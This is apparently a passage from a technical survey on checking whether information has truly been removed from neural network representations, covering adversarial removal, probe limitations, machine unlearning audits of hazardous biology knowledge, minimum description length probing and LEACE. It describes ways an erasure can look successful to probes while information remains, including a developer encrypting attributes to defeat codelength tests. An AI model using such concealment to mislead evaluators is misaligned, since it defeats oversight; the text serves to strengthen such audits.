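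Some removal methods train a probe, called the adversary, as part of the procedure. The encoder, the part of the network that produces the representation, learns to do a useful task while the adversary is trained to predict the sensitive label from the encoder's output. The encoder receives the adversary's training signal with the sign reversed, so it changes in ways that make the adversary less accurate. Even when the adversary's accuracy falls to chance, the representation may still contain information about the label.

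*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested that conclusion on tweets. An encoder learned to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, while an adversary tried to predict the writer's race, which the dataset's creators had estimated from location and wording. The data were balanced, so guessing race would be right 50% of the time and a tweet's sentiment gave no clue to it. When the encoder was trained without an adversary, a probe recovered race from its output with 64.5% accuracy. When it was trained with one, the adversary's accuracy stayed around chance throughout training and was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data.

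Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets. It recovered race with 56.0% accuracy, and with 59.7% accuracy on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training. When the encoder's task was instead to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, the new classifier's accuracy was 63.1%.

The two classifiers had the same architecture, so the difference must come from how they were trained. The adversary probably did worse because the encoder kept changing in response to it, whereas the encoder stayed fixed while the new classifier was trained. Overfitting does not explain the gap, because new classifiers also recovered the labels from the tweets used for adversarial training. Rare words may be part of the reason, since the tweets that new classifiers consistently got right contained rarer words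 than the tweets they disagreed on. An encoder has few chances to adjust to words that seldom appear in training.

Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn its main task. Making the adversary larger didn't help with race at all.

A leak that looks minor for one text can matter for a collection. An accuracy of 59.7% implies only about 0.03 bits of information per tweet, but the race dataset averages about 21 tweets per user. If the classifier's errors on different tweets were independent, a majority vote over 21 tweets would be right about 82% of the time. Errors on tweets by the same person are probably correlated, so the real gain would be smaller.

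### When a linear probe fails

A new linear probe can also miss information that a more flexible one finds. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in a network small enough that every feature can be traced. Each input has 16 features, each present 10% of the time. The network compresses them into a hidden state of four numbers and is trained to reconstruct all 16 from it. Samanta and colleagues then trained the network to stop reconstructing one feature, B, while still reconstructing the others.

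Each probe's AUROC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random input with B than to a random input without it. Chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1. Before suppression, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.87, and boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, had 0.93. After suppression with the whole network free to change, logistic regression fell to 0.51 but boosted trees still reached 0.72, so an evaluator who used only logistic regression would have wrongly concluded that B was gone.

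Suppression had shrunk B's contribution to the hidden state to about a hundredth of its original size. The other features usually mask such a small signal, but in about a fifth of inputs none of them is present. The hidden state is then exactly zero if B is absent and slightly nonzero if B is present. A tree can learn to detect this difference, which by a rough calculation would alone give an AUROC of about 0.69, so it may explain most of the result.

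A linear probe can get worse even when the feature hasn't changed. In one comparison, Samanta and colleagues trained the network to reconstruct the other 15 features while keeping B at zero in every input, which left B's contribution unchanged. Logistic regression's score still fell from 0.87 to 0.70, while the score for boosted trees stayed at 0.93.

Samanta and colleagues also added random noise to the hidden states, equal to 10% of the states' typical size before suppression. The boosted trees then fell to 0.50 on the suppressed network, compared with 0.92 on the original network with the same noise. By itself this is another failed probe, but the network is simple enough that their figures also give an upper bound on the information about B. If an adversary already knows every feature except B, B can only be easier to find, because the features are independent. That leaves B's tiny contribution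 plus the noise, and Shannon's formula for a noisy channel limits the information about B to roughly 0.02 bits, compared with the 0.47 bits needed to specify whether B is present.

That bound holds only if the adversary receives the noisy states. Given the clean ones, the same adversary could subtract the other features and read B exactly. An evaluator usually cannot repeat the calculation for a language model, because its features are neither independent nor known in advance.

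### Probes that generate text

A similar gap appears in language models treated with RMU. Li and colleagues had tested these models with linear probes that only chose among the four options of a multiple-choice question. An unlearning method can defeat such a probe by scrambling the ranking of the options at a single position, even if the model still contains the information needed to write an answer.

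Reisizadeh and colleagues attached decoders to each layer to generate free text. They initialized each one from the unlearned model's own decoder, and used a language model to grade the answers to the biology questions. RMU had looked better than two rival methods on the ordinary multiple-choice test because its accuracy was lower, at 31.2% compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. But it leaked substantially more than either under the text-generating probe.

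This result undermines the earlier linear probes as evidence of removal. It is less clear how much of the new decoders' output came from the models' own knowledge of the hazardous material, because Reisizadeh and colleagues probed the original and unlearned models but no model that had never seen the data. A decoder for a seven-billion-parameter model has about 130 million weights, and in the news task they trained it on only 80 questions and answers. The decoder could have learned what a typical answer looks like, which would raise its score on the remaining questions even if the model had never seen the articles.

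The missing comparison matters most for tasks like hazardous biology, where a model can often give a partly correct answer using ordinary biology, which the unlearning method was supposed to preserve. It matters less when the task is to recover a long passage of a news article, because a model is unlikely to guess the passage word for word, so recovering it is good evidence that the model had stored it.

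The theorem behind these experiments, which concerns how much a hidden state can contain that the output does not, has a related problem. Let S be the answer, C the prompt, R the hidden state and O the output. The theorem compares a lower bound on I(S;R) with an upper bound on I(S;O|C), the information the output adds about the answer once the prompt is known. Only the second quantity is conditioned on the prompt. The network computes R from the prompt, and O depends only on the prompt and random sampling, so neither adds information about S once the prompt is known. Both I(S;R|C) and I(S;O|C) are therefore zero in every such model, including one that answers every question correctly.

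Dropping the condition on both sides would make the two quantities comparable, but it would not measure stored knowledge. S varies from question to question, and the question usually determines the answer. A hidden state that identifies the question therefore has high mutual information with the answer, even in a model that has never encountered the fact. The theorem also assumes that the hidden state contains random noise independent of the prompt and the answer, but an ordinary network has no such noise.

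Even without the theorem, a hidden state can contain an answer that the output doesn't reveal, because the output need not depend on every direction in the hidden state. How often unlearning hides an answer in this way is an open question that only experiments can settle.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose an unlearning method, PARS, which trains the model against decoders attached to several layers. In the example about Elton John and David Furnish's stag party, a probe at layer 28 recovers the correct year from models treated with other methods but produces nonsense from the PARS model. They call this "genuine erasure". But PARS trained this model to defeat such decoders at four layers, including layer 28, so the example is open to the same objection as the adversary in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment.

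### What a successful probe has learned

A probe that succeeds on new examples proves that the representation contains information about the label, but not that the network learned the property. The probe is also trained, so it may have learned to compute the property itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking probes with a meaningless control task. At the time, many researchers trained probes to identify a word's part of speech from its hidden state. Hewitt and Liang also trained these probes to predict a random label assigned to each distinct word, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3. No network could have learned these labels in advance, so a probe that predicts them well must have recognized the words and memorized their labels. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus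 its accuracy on the control task.

A high score on the control task is consistent with Fano's inequality. The hidden state identifies the word, and the word determines the random label, so the hidden state does contain information about the label. Selectivity matters for claims about what the network learned, but someone who wants to keep gender out of stored embeddings should worry about any successful probe, selective or not, because an adversary can train the same one.

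When probing for stored facts, the evaluator can prevent this kind of memorization by testing the probe on facts it wasn't trained on. If the facts are unrelated, learning one invented author's birthday doesn't help the probe predict another's. The probe can still make educated guesses, which a control task with random answers does not measure.

### Probes that use the wrong feature

Even a selective probe may rely on a feature that is only correlated with the label. In a set of biographies where most nurses are women, a gender probe can score well by detecting nurses. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the features for gender are sufficient to classify every example correctly.

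Their proof concerns linear probes that maximize the margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest example. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if it trains long enough on data that a straight boundary can separate. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, one for gender and one for profession. A female nurse is at (1, 1), a male surgeon at (−1, −1), a female surgeon at (3, −1) and a male nurse at (−3, 1). The gender coordinate alone separates the women from the men with a margin of 1. A boundary that weights both coordinates equally separates them with a margin of 1.41. The probe therefore uses profession as well as gender, because profession helps separate the female nurse and the male surgeon, the two people closest to the boundary based on gender alone.

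A probe's accuracy after removal is hard to interpret when the removed information is correlated with the model's task. Kumar and colleagues trained a model to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and used an adversary to remove information about whether the second sentence contained a negation word such as "never". They varied how often the contradiction and negation labels agreed, and found that the probe's accuracy leveled off above 50%, at a value that depended on this agreement. If the labels agree on 80% of examples, a probe that detects only contradiction will be right about negation 80% of the time, even if the adversary has removed every feature that comes from negation itself.

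Whether 80% probe accuracy counts as a failure depends on how removal is defined. Kumar and colleagues consider a concept removed when no feature that it causes remains, and by that standard 80% could be a perfect result. If removal requires the representation to be independent of the concept's label, the same accuracy is a leak of 0.28 bits, and removing it would damage the model's ability to detect contradictions. An evaluator can separate the two cases by holding the other label fixed. For example, a gender probe trained and tested only on surgeons cannot improve its accuracy by using information about who is a surgeon.

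Removal methods that use a probe to decide what to delete have the same problem. One such method repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes the direction it uses. Kumar and colleagues applied it to models they had trained not to use the unwanted concept, so a good method should have left their performance unchanged. On the contradiction task, this method eventually reduced the models to random guessing whenever the two labels were correlated.

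### The network that never saw the class

The clearest evidence that successful probes need a baseline comes from image recognition. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes and cats, and applied several methods for unlearning one class. They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its last hidden layer, using labeled pictures from all ten classes. As a baseline, they did the same with a retain-only model, trained from scratch without any pictures of the forgotten class.

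| Network | Output accuracy on the forgotten class | Linear-probe accuracy on the forgotten class |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98% | 94.02% |
| Retain-only model | 0% | 77.35% |
| Unlearned with SalUn | 0% | 92.57% |
| Unlearned with random labels | 0% | 92.49% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0% | 74.79% |
| Unlearned with NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.09% |
| Unlearned with SVD | 0% | 61.80% |

The retain-only model was trained without any airplane pictures, yet a linear probe on its features correctly identified 77% of them. A network that learns to tell birds from trucks develops features for wings, wheels and sky, and a combination of these also picks out most airplanes. The probe learned from its own training pictures which combination goes with the label "airplane".

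The evidence that information remains is strong only for SalUn and random labels, which score about 15 points above the network that never had the information (second row of the table). Without that comparison, all five unlearned networks would appear to have kept a great deal. The results for SalUn and random labels also fit Gao and colleagues' explanation of how unlearning usually works. Pictures of the forgotten class still form a tight cluster in the hidden layer, but the last layer's weights for that class now point away from the cluster. When the researchers let several of the methods change only the last layer, accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to zero or close to it.

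The other three methods score below the retain-only model, but this does not prove that they removed more information. A linear probe may have missed information that they hid, as in the experiment by Samanta and colleagues. The methods may also have damaged features that the network would have learned anyway from other pictures. Gao and colleagues treat low probe scores as an improvement and propose a modification that lowers one method's score to 31%. If the goal is retraining equivalence, a score so far below the retain-only model's 77% indicates a problem, because it distinguishes the unlearned network from one that never saw the class.

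Baseline scores can also be odd. On CIFAR-100, the probe correctly labeled 85.2% of the forgotten class's images in the retain-only model but only 75.0% in the original. Training on a class cannot plausibly remove information about it. The score counts only images of the forgotten class, so a probe that applies that label too readily scores higher, and because the class is one of 100, this barely lowers accuracy on the others.

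A single retrained network is a weak standard for comparison because training is partly random. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten networks from scratch without the forgotten class and compared their representations of that class. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, pairs of retrained networks scored between about 0.78 and 0.84. Each of the seven unlearning methods they tested had an average similarity to the retrained networks of 0.63 or less. An eleventh retrained network fell within the range, as expected. Yong and colleagues conclude that a network outside the range differs measurably from a retrained one, but they don't treat a score inside it as proof that the class has been forgotten.

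Retraining ten small image classifiers takes little compute, but training even one retain-only large language model may take too much, so many studies of language models compare the unlearned model only with the original. Such a comparison can show that a probe's accuracy fell from 90% to 75%, but not whether a model without the knowledge would have scored 50% or 75%.

### Can a low residual serve as a certificate?

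Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, did include a retrained model. Their aim was to measure how much information unlearning had removed and how much it had left behind. The label Y records whether a text belongs to the forget set. They divide the information that the original model's hidden state B contains about Y into two parts:

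I(Y;B) = removed information + residual information.

The residual is the information about the label Y that B shares with the unlearned model's hidden state U. To estimate it, Goel and colleagues train one logistic regression probe on B and another on U, both from the final hidden layer, and require the two probes to make the same predictions. The estimate is the entropy of Y minus the probes' average loss. If the label can be predicted from only one of the hidden states, the probes can't use that information and still agree, so the residual is low.

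On the TOFU task of unlearning invented authors, a Llama model treated with gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set, had a residual of 0.41 bits. RMU had the lowest residual of the five methods, at 0.08 bits, and a model retrained without the forget set had 0.002. Two attacks that try to restore unlearned knowledge were also more successful on models with higher residuals. A residual of 0.41 bits, when a retrained model has almost none, is therefore good evidence that unlearning left some information behind.

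The exact figures deserve less trust. Every unlearning method starts from the same original model, so the removed and residual parts should add up to the same total. For Llama they add up to 0.63 bits with gradient ascent (0.22 removed and 0.41 residual) and 0.89 bits with RMU (0.81 and 0.08). At least one of these totals must be off by 0.13 bits or more, which is greater than RMU's residual. Goel and colleagues also support their use of probes with a version of Fano's inequality that gives no information for two-valued labels. It subtracts log 2 from an entropy that can't exceed log 2, so its lower bound on the error rate is never above zero. The binary form given earlier avoids this problem.

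Goel and colleagues suggest that as the residual approaches zero, it could potentially serve as "a robust certificate of unlearning". Their estimate of the residual cannot certify unlearning, because it is a lower bound. They acknowledge this and argue that a lower bound is enough for detecting risk. That is true when the estimate is high, but an estimate of 0.002 bits is compatible with a residual of a full bit.

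Several of the earlier examples would pass such a test. Logistic regression finds nothing in two random digits that reveal a label only when compared, and almost nothing in the suppressed network where boosted trees still detected feature B. A model that stores hazardous biology knowledge in its early layers and removes it before the final layer would also score zero, because the test probes only that layer.

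The true residual would also be a poor certificate of removal. If hidden states identify the text, as Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies for most current language models, then B and U each determine Y, whether the text is in the forget set. They therefore share all the information about Y, and the true residual is the full entropy of Y, even for the retrained model. The measured value of 0.002 bits reflects only what logistic regression can easily find. It also concerns which texts were in the forget set, whereas someone worried about hazardous knowledge wants to know whether the model still contains what those texts said.

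RMU had the lowest residual of the five methods in all three model families that Goel and colleagues tested, but it did poorly when Reisizadeh and colleagues drew many answers to each TOFU question from a smaller Llama model treated with it. That model's leakage score over 64 attempts was 96.7, compared with 84.3 for the original model before unlearning. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, since this comparison also lacks a model that was never trained on the TOFU authors, but the result fits with Deeb and Roger's success in recovering knowledge from RMU models by retraining.

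## Measuring how hard information is to extract with minimum description length

A probe's final accuracy does not show how much training data the probe needed. One probe may learn to predict gender from 100 labeled vectors, while another needs 10,000 to reach the same accuracy. This difference matters if an adversary has few labels. It could also show that an erasure method has made a label harder to extract, even though a well-trained probe can still predict it.

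*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring accuracy and effort together, in bits. The method comes from the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation of the data is the one that lets someone transmit both the explanation and the data in the fewest bits.

### The online code

Suppose a sender has 10,000 representations and their binary labels, and a receiver has only the representations. The sender could use the uniform code, which transmits each label as one bit, for a total of 10,000 bits. If both parties have a good probe, the sender can use fewer bits, because a label that the probe assigns probability p takes only −log₂ p bits. A label assigned 90% probability takes 0.15 bits, while one assigned 1% takes 6.6 bits.

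The receiver doesn't have a trained probe at the start, and sending its weights would also cost bits. The online code gets around this. The two parties agree in advance on a type of probe, a training procedure and a random seed, and then proceed in blocks:

1. The sender transmits the first block of labels with the uniform code.
2. Both parties train a probe on all the labels transmitted so far. Their probes are identical, because they use the same data and the same seed.
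3. The sender uses the probe to encode the next block, and the receiver uses it to decode the block.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label.

If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂, …, t_S and each label has K possible values, the total codelength is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their representations),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels. Nobody has to transmit anything to compute this. An evaluator trains a probe on larger and larger portions of the data and adds up its losses on the portions that follow. The probe predicts every label before training on it, so memorizing old labels does not shorten the code unless they help predict new ones.

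The following table compares two representations, A and B, with blocks ending at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels.

| Labels | Cost with A | Cost with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 100 × 1 = 100 bits | 100 × 1 = 100 bits |
| 101 to 1,000 | 900 × 0.30 = 270 bits | 900 × 1.0 = 900 bits |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 9,000 × 0.29 = 2,610 bits | 9,000 × 0.5 = 4,500 bits |
| Total | 2,980 bits | 5,500 bits |

Both codes are shorter than the uniform code's 10,000 bits, so both representations contain information about the label. With A, the probe learned almost everything it could from the first 100 labels. With B, it learned nothing from the first 100 and had made only partial progress after 1,000. A probe trained on all 10,000 labels might still be equally accurate on both.

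Voita and Titov also tested a variational code, which does transmit the probe. The sender transmits a probability distribution β over the weights instead of exact weights. This takes D(β‖α) bits, where α is a distribution agreed in advance. The total code length is this plus the average number of bits needed to encode the labels with weights drawn from β. Weights that can vary without harming the predictions need little precision and take few bits, so a simple rule gives a short code. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes both methods as universal codes, which turn a family of predictors into a single code.

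### What a short code proves

On average, no code can transmit labels in fewer bits than the uncertainty that remains given the representations. Subtracting the codelength per label from the label's entropy therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information between labels and representations, apart from sampling error. If the two labels are equally common, A contains at least 0.70 bits about each label and B at least 0.45.

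A short code is also strong evidence against chance. If the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to the representations, all 2^10,000 possible sequences are equally likely, and at most one in 2^20 of them (about one in a million) can have a code that saves 20 bits or more. This bound holds only if the evaluator chose the probe and its settings before seeing the labels. Someone who tried eight settings and kept the best should add three bits to the codelength to tell the receiver which one to use.

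A long code has no such guarantee, for the same reason that a failed probe does not prove absence.

### Real and random labels

Voita and Titov tested their method on ELMo, an early language model, using about 950,000 words of news text labeled with their parts of speech. For comparison, they used Hewitt and Liang's control task, which assigns each word a random tag. The table gives results for earlier researchers' default probe, with codelengths in thousands of bits. The uniform code would take about 5,100 thousand bits.

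| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

In layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. That layer represents each word without its context, which is enough to look up a random tag but not always to tell whether "run" is a noun or a verb. The code for the random tags was still 75% longer, because the probe had to learn them word by word. The variational code gave similar results, and its training also removed unnecessary units from the probe. For layer 1, the probe kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones.

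Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 comparison with ten probe designs, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. Accuracy ranked the real and random tags wrongly in eight of the ten, while codelength ranked them correctly in all ten. Changing only the random seed could reverse the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2, but their codelengths stayed well apart across five seeds. All ten designs were ordinary neural networks, so the result does not show that codelength would be as stable across very different kinds of probe.

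Their experiments with untrained networks are closer to the problem of verifying removal. They replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones and probed the result. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, accuracy in layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. An evaluator comparing an edited network with a baseline may therefore find a clear difference in codelength but only a small one in accuracy.

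### Codelength as a test of erasure

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, used codelength to judge how well they had removed race, gender and age from BERT's representations. They added a small network, the scrubber, and trained it together with BERT to do a useful task while making an adversary as uncertain as possible about the sensitive label. They then trained new probes on the scrubber's output, because Elazar and Goldberg had shown that an adversary's failure during training is weak evidence that the information is gone.

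Their experiments give another reason to use new probes. They tried penalizing the scrubber whenever the adversary assigned high probability to the correct label. When the label had only two values, the scrubber learned to make the adversary predict the wrong one, which left the information in place for any new probe to extract.

The table shows Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' results for race in tweets and gender in biographies. They published the codelengths per 1,000 labels, converted here to bits per label. The probe's F1 score combines precision and recall, and random guessing gives 50.

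| Representation | Race: F1 | Race: bits per label | Gender: F1 | Gender: bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 74.3 | 1.46 | 99.2 | 0.11 |
| BERT trained on the useful task only | 81.7 | 1.06 | 62.3 | 1.74 |
| Output of the scrubber | 58.2 | 1.75 | 57.1 | 1.74 |

Training BERT to recognize a tweet's sentiment made race easier to extract, and scrubbing reversed this. For gender, almost all of the increase in codelength came from training BERT to predict occupations, without trying to remove gender information. Scrubbing lowered the F1 score by another five points but barely changed the codelength.

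The code lengths are hard to interpret because a binary label should never take much more than one bit to encode. The sender could always tell the receiver to use the uniform code instead, which would add only one bit in total. Yet most of the codes in the table are longer than the uniform code, even for tweets from which a probe predicts race with an F1 score of 81.7. A likely cause is that the probe, a standard neural network with default settings, fits its training data too closely and makes confident mistakes, which take many bits to correct. The rise from 1.46 to 1.75 bits is consistent with successful scrubbing, but it does not mean that the representation lost 0.29 bits of information about race.

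Training intended to reduce a bias can make that bias easier to extract. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) studied models that judge whether one sentence implies another. In the training data, the answer is usually yes when every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so models learn to rely on word overlap. Debiasing methods use a weak model to identify examples that can be solved by word overlap, and train the main model to depend less on those examples.

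Mendelson and Belinkov trained linear probes to detect the overlap. On the MNLI dataset, the online code for an ordinary model was 3.2 times shorter than the uniform code. For the eight debiased models it was 3.6 to 4.9 times shorter, so the overlap was easier to extract from them. Yet all eight did better on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Stronger debiasing generally made the overlap even easier to extract. On the SNLI dataset, five of seven methods made the overlap easier to extract, and the other two made it slightly harder.

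These results are more convincing than a long code after scrubbing, because a short code proves that the information is present. They concern methods meant to change a model's predictions, not to erase information from its representations. Researchers have since also reported codelengths for nonlinear erasure methods, where success would mean a long code, which is weaker evidence.

### Labels that only look random

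Pseudorandom labels show that a code can be long even when the representations fully determine the labels. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret seed into a long sequence of bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. Cryptographers widely believe that such generators exist. Suppose each of 10,000 representations contains a serial number, and its label is the bit at that position in the output of a generator with a 256-bit seed. Anyone with the seed can compute every label from its representation, so the mutual information is about one bit per label, which is the maximum. A sender could transmit all the labels by sending the seed and a short program.

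The online code would nevertheless take almost 10,000 bits. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues proved in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that any efficient observer needs more than n − 2 − nε bits on average to encode n bits of a generator's output, where ε is the observer's negligible advantage in telling the output from true randomness. The bound holds because a code almost never saves 20 bits on real coin flips, by the counting argument above. If it often did so on pseudorandom labels, computing the codelength would be an efficient way to tell them from coin flips, and the generator would not be secure.

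Pseudorandom labels have a very short description that the online code does not find, whereas the earlier lookup table filled in by coin flips has no short description at all. Despite its name, the method reports only an upper bound on the minimum codelength. A developer could exploit this by replacing the gender information in each vector with an encrypted copy that includes a fresh random number. The codelength would rise to that of the uniform code, but anyone with the key could still read every person's gender.

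Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a secure cipher, but much weaker scrambling can defeat a particular probe. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a label that records whether a secret subset of the input's d bits contains an odd number of ones. Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, recovers the rule exactly from d independent examples. If d is 200, a sender using this method could transmit 10,000 labels in a few hundred bits. A neural network trained in the usual way often fails to learn such a rule when the subset is large, so a sender using one could need close to 10,000 bits.

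### Dataset size and block schedule

Even with the same probe, the result depends on how much data the evaluator has. In the worked example, an evaluator with only the first 1,000 labels would get a codelength of 1,000 bits for B, the same as the uniform code, and might conclude that information about the label had been removed. With 10,000 labels, the codelength for B is 4,500 bits shorter than the uniform code.

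Whitney and colleagues found this problem when they compared ELMo's layers on a part-of-speech task. With 461 examples, the code for layer 0 was 12% shorter than the code for layer 1, but with 474,838 examples it was 76% longer. A developer comparing two erasure methods could likewise choose a different one depending on how many examples the test uses.

The description length also depends on the block schedule. Suppose the evaluator of B trains one more probe after 3,000 labels, and it shortens the code for the remaining 7,000 to 0.3 bits per label. The total falls from 5,500 to 4,100 bits, although the representation is the same. Voita and Titov used blocks ending at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 50% and 100% of the data, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues followed them. A shared schedule makes results easier to compare, but they still depend on dataset size.

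### Surplus description length

Whitney and colleagues proposed surplus description length to remove that dependence. The ordinary codelength keeps growing with the dataset whenever some uncertainty about the label remains, because every new label costs something. They instead choose a target loss ε and count only the bits spent above it:

SDL = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …,

where L(i) is the expected loss on a new example of a probe trained on i examples. Once the probe reaches the target, further data add nothing, provided that more data never make the probe worse. The result measures the cost of learning to predict the label to a chosen standard.

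With a target of 0.3 bits, A's surplus in the worked example is 70 bits, all from the first 100 labels. B has accumulated 700 bits from the first 1,000 labels and 1,800 from the rest, and its probe has still not reached the target, so the evaluator can report only that the surplus is more than 2,500 bits. In the ELMo experiment, Whitney and colleagues likewise reported only lower bounds for all three layers with 461 examples. With the full dataset, they obtained estimates for layers 1 and 2 but still only a lower bound for layer 0.

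This improves comparisons between representations because it prevents an evaluator from ranking them before there is enough data to support a ranking. It is less helpful for certifying erasure. If erasure succeeded perfectly and the two labels were equally common, no probe could get its expected loss below one bit per label, so the surplus for any lower target would be infinite. A finite test can show only that the surplus exceeds some number, and it would give the same result if the information were still present but a probe needed ten times as much data to extract it.

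The evaluator also has to choose the target loss. Whitney and colleagues suggest using the loss of a large model trained on the raw data, but that loss doesn't show how much prediction is harmful, which is what matters for erasure. The surplus also depends on the learning algorithm, and Whitney and colleagues suggest combining several. This would help against the weaknesses of any one probe, but not against labels that none of the algorithms can learn.

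A later variant needs no target. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) subtract from the description length the trained model's loss on new data, multiplied by the number of training examples. If the final probes for A and B both reach 0.29 bits per label, the excess is 80 bits for A and 2,600 for B. Donoway and colleagues designed the measure to study whether further training teaches a model a new ability or brings out one it already has. A value near zero is ambiguous as a test of erasure. Random labels give zero on average because there is nothing to learn, but a label that a probe can read almost immediately also gives a very low value because there is little to learn.

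### What a longer code after erasure shows

If an evaluator keeps the labels, probe, block schedule and dataset size fixed, a clearly longer code after erasure shows that the label has become harder for that probe to learn. The probe may need more examples, end up less accurate, or both, and the total code length doesn't show which. For example, a representation would also have a total of 5,500 bits, like B, if every label after the first 100 took about 0.545 bits, but its probe would have stopped improving early, while the probe on B was still improving. The evaluator should look at the number of bits per label in each block. If it is still falling in the last block, an adversary with more data will probably do better.

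Repeating the measurement with shuffled labels also helps, because it shows the code length the same probe produces when there is nothing to find. That would make it much easier to interpret the codes in the scrubbing experiment that were longer than one bit per label. However, even if the code length with the real labels exactly matched the one with shuffled labels, that would show only that this probe found nothing.

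The code can get longer while the mutual information stays the same. In the biographies, training BERT on occupations lengthened the code for gender from 0.11 to 1.74 bits per label. If the trained network still gives every biography its own vector, the vectors contain exactly as much information about gender as before. Training would then have changed only how easily one kind of neural network, with about 257,000 training examples, could find that information.

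## Proofs that no linear classifier can recover a concept

For linear predictors, a developer can rely on a proof instead of searching for a better probe. If the representations meet one simple condition, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, and the developer can enforce that condition with a single formula.

A linear predictor computes a score s = a·r + b from a representation r, where a contains one weight per coordinate and b is a constant. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) calls a representation linearly guarded if, for every loss that is convex in the score, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant score. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two scores is never higher than the average of the losses at those scores. Logistic regression minimizes cross-entropy loss, which is convex. For this loss, guardedness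 means that the representation gives linear classifiers zero usable information about the label.

### Deleting one direction at a time

Earlier researchers tried to reach this condition by trial and error. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, the probe-and-delete method that Kumar and colleagues found could reduce a model to random guessing. The method usually takes many rounds, because a new classifier can often find another useful direction in what remains. It stops when new classifiers do no better than guessing the most common label.

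Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. At first, a linear classifier perfectly separated words associated with men from words associated with women. After 35 rounds of deletion, its accuracy was 49.3%. A small neural network trained on the edited vectors still reached 85.0%.

Every round also deletes whatever else the direction encoded. When Belrose and colleagues used the method to remove parts of speech from BERT, 20 rounds deleted 360 dimensions, and classifiers still did better than guessing the most common tag. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that deleting only the direction that connects the average vectors of the two classes hid gender about as well as 35 rounds did.

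### Why equal means are enough

That projection works because, as Belrose and colleagues proved, a representation is linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same mean vector. The class means are equal exactly when every coordinate has zero covariance with the label.

Suppose the vectors from women's and men's biographies have the same mean μ, and take any linear predictor.

1. Because the predictor is linear, its average score for women equals its score at their mean vector, a·μ + b. Its average score for men is the same.
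2. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within each group is at least the loss at the group's average score.
3. A predictor that gives everyone the score a·μ + b therefore does at least as well.

For example, suppose a logistic regression gives half of the women a score of 2 and the other half a score of −2. Its average loss on women is 1.13 nats. If it gave all of them a score of 0, the average loss would be 0.69 nats.

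The converse is that some linear predictor beats the constant whenever the means differ. Let Z be 1 for women and 0 for men, let p be the proportion of women, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the two mean vectors. The best constant predictor gives everyone probability p of being a woman. If someone now changes the weights slightly from zero, the slope of the expected cross-entropy loss is

E[(p − Z)R] = −Cov(R,Z) = −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

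If the class means differ, the slope of the loss is not zero, and a small step in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss. Belrose and colleagues prove the same result for any number of classes. An evaluator can therefore check whether any linear classifier can recover the concept by comparing the average representation of each class.

### The smallest edit that equalizes the means

Let c be the covariance between the representation and a two-valued label. Multiplying every vector by a matrix A changes this covariance to Ac, so the edited vectors are linearly guarded exactly when Ac = 0. Many matrices satisfy this, including the one that turns every vector into zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit that satisfies it with the smallest average squared change to the vectors:

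r′ = r − W⁺PW(r − μ),

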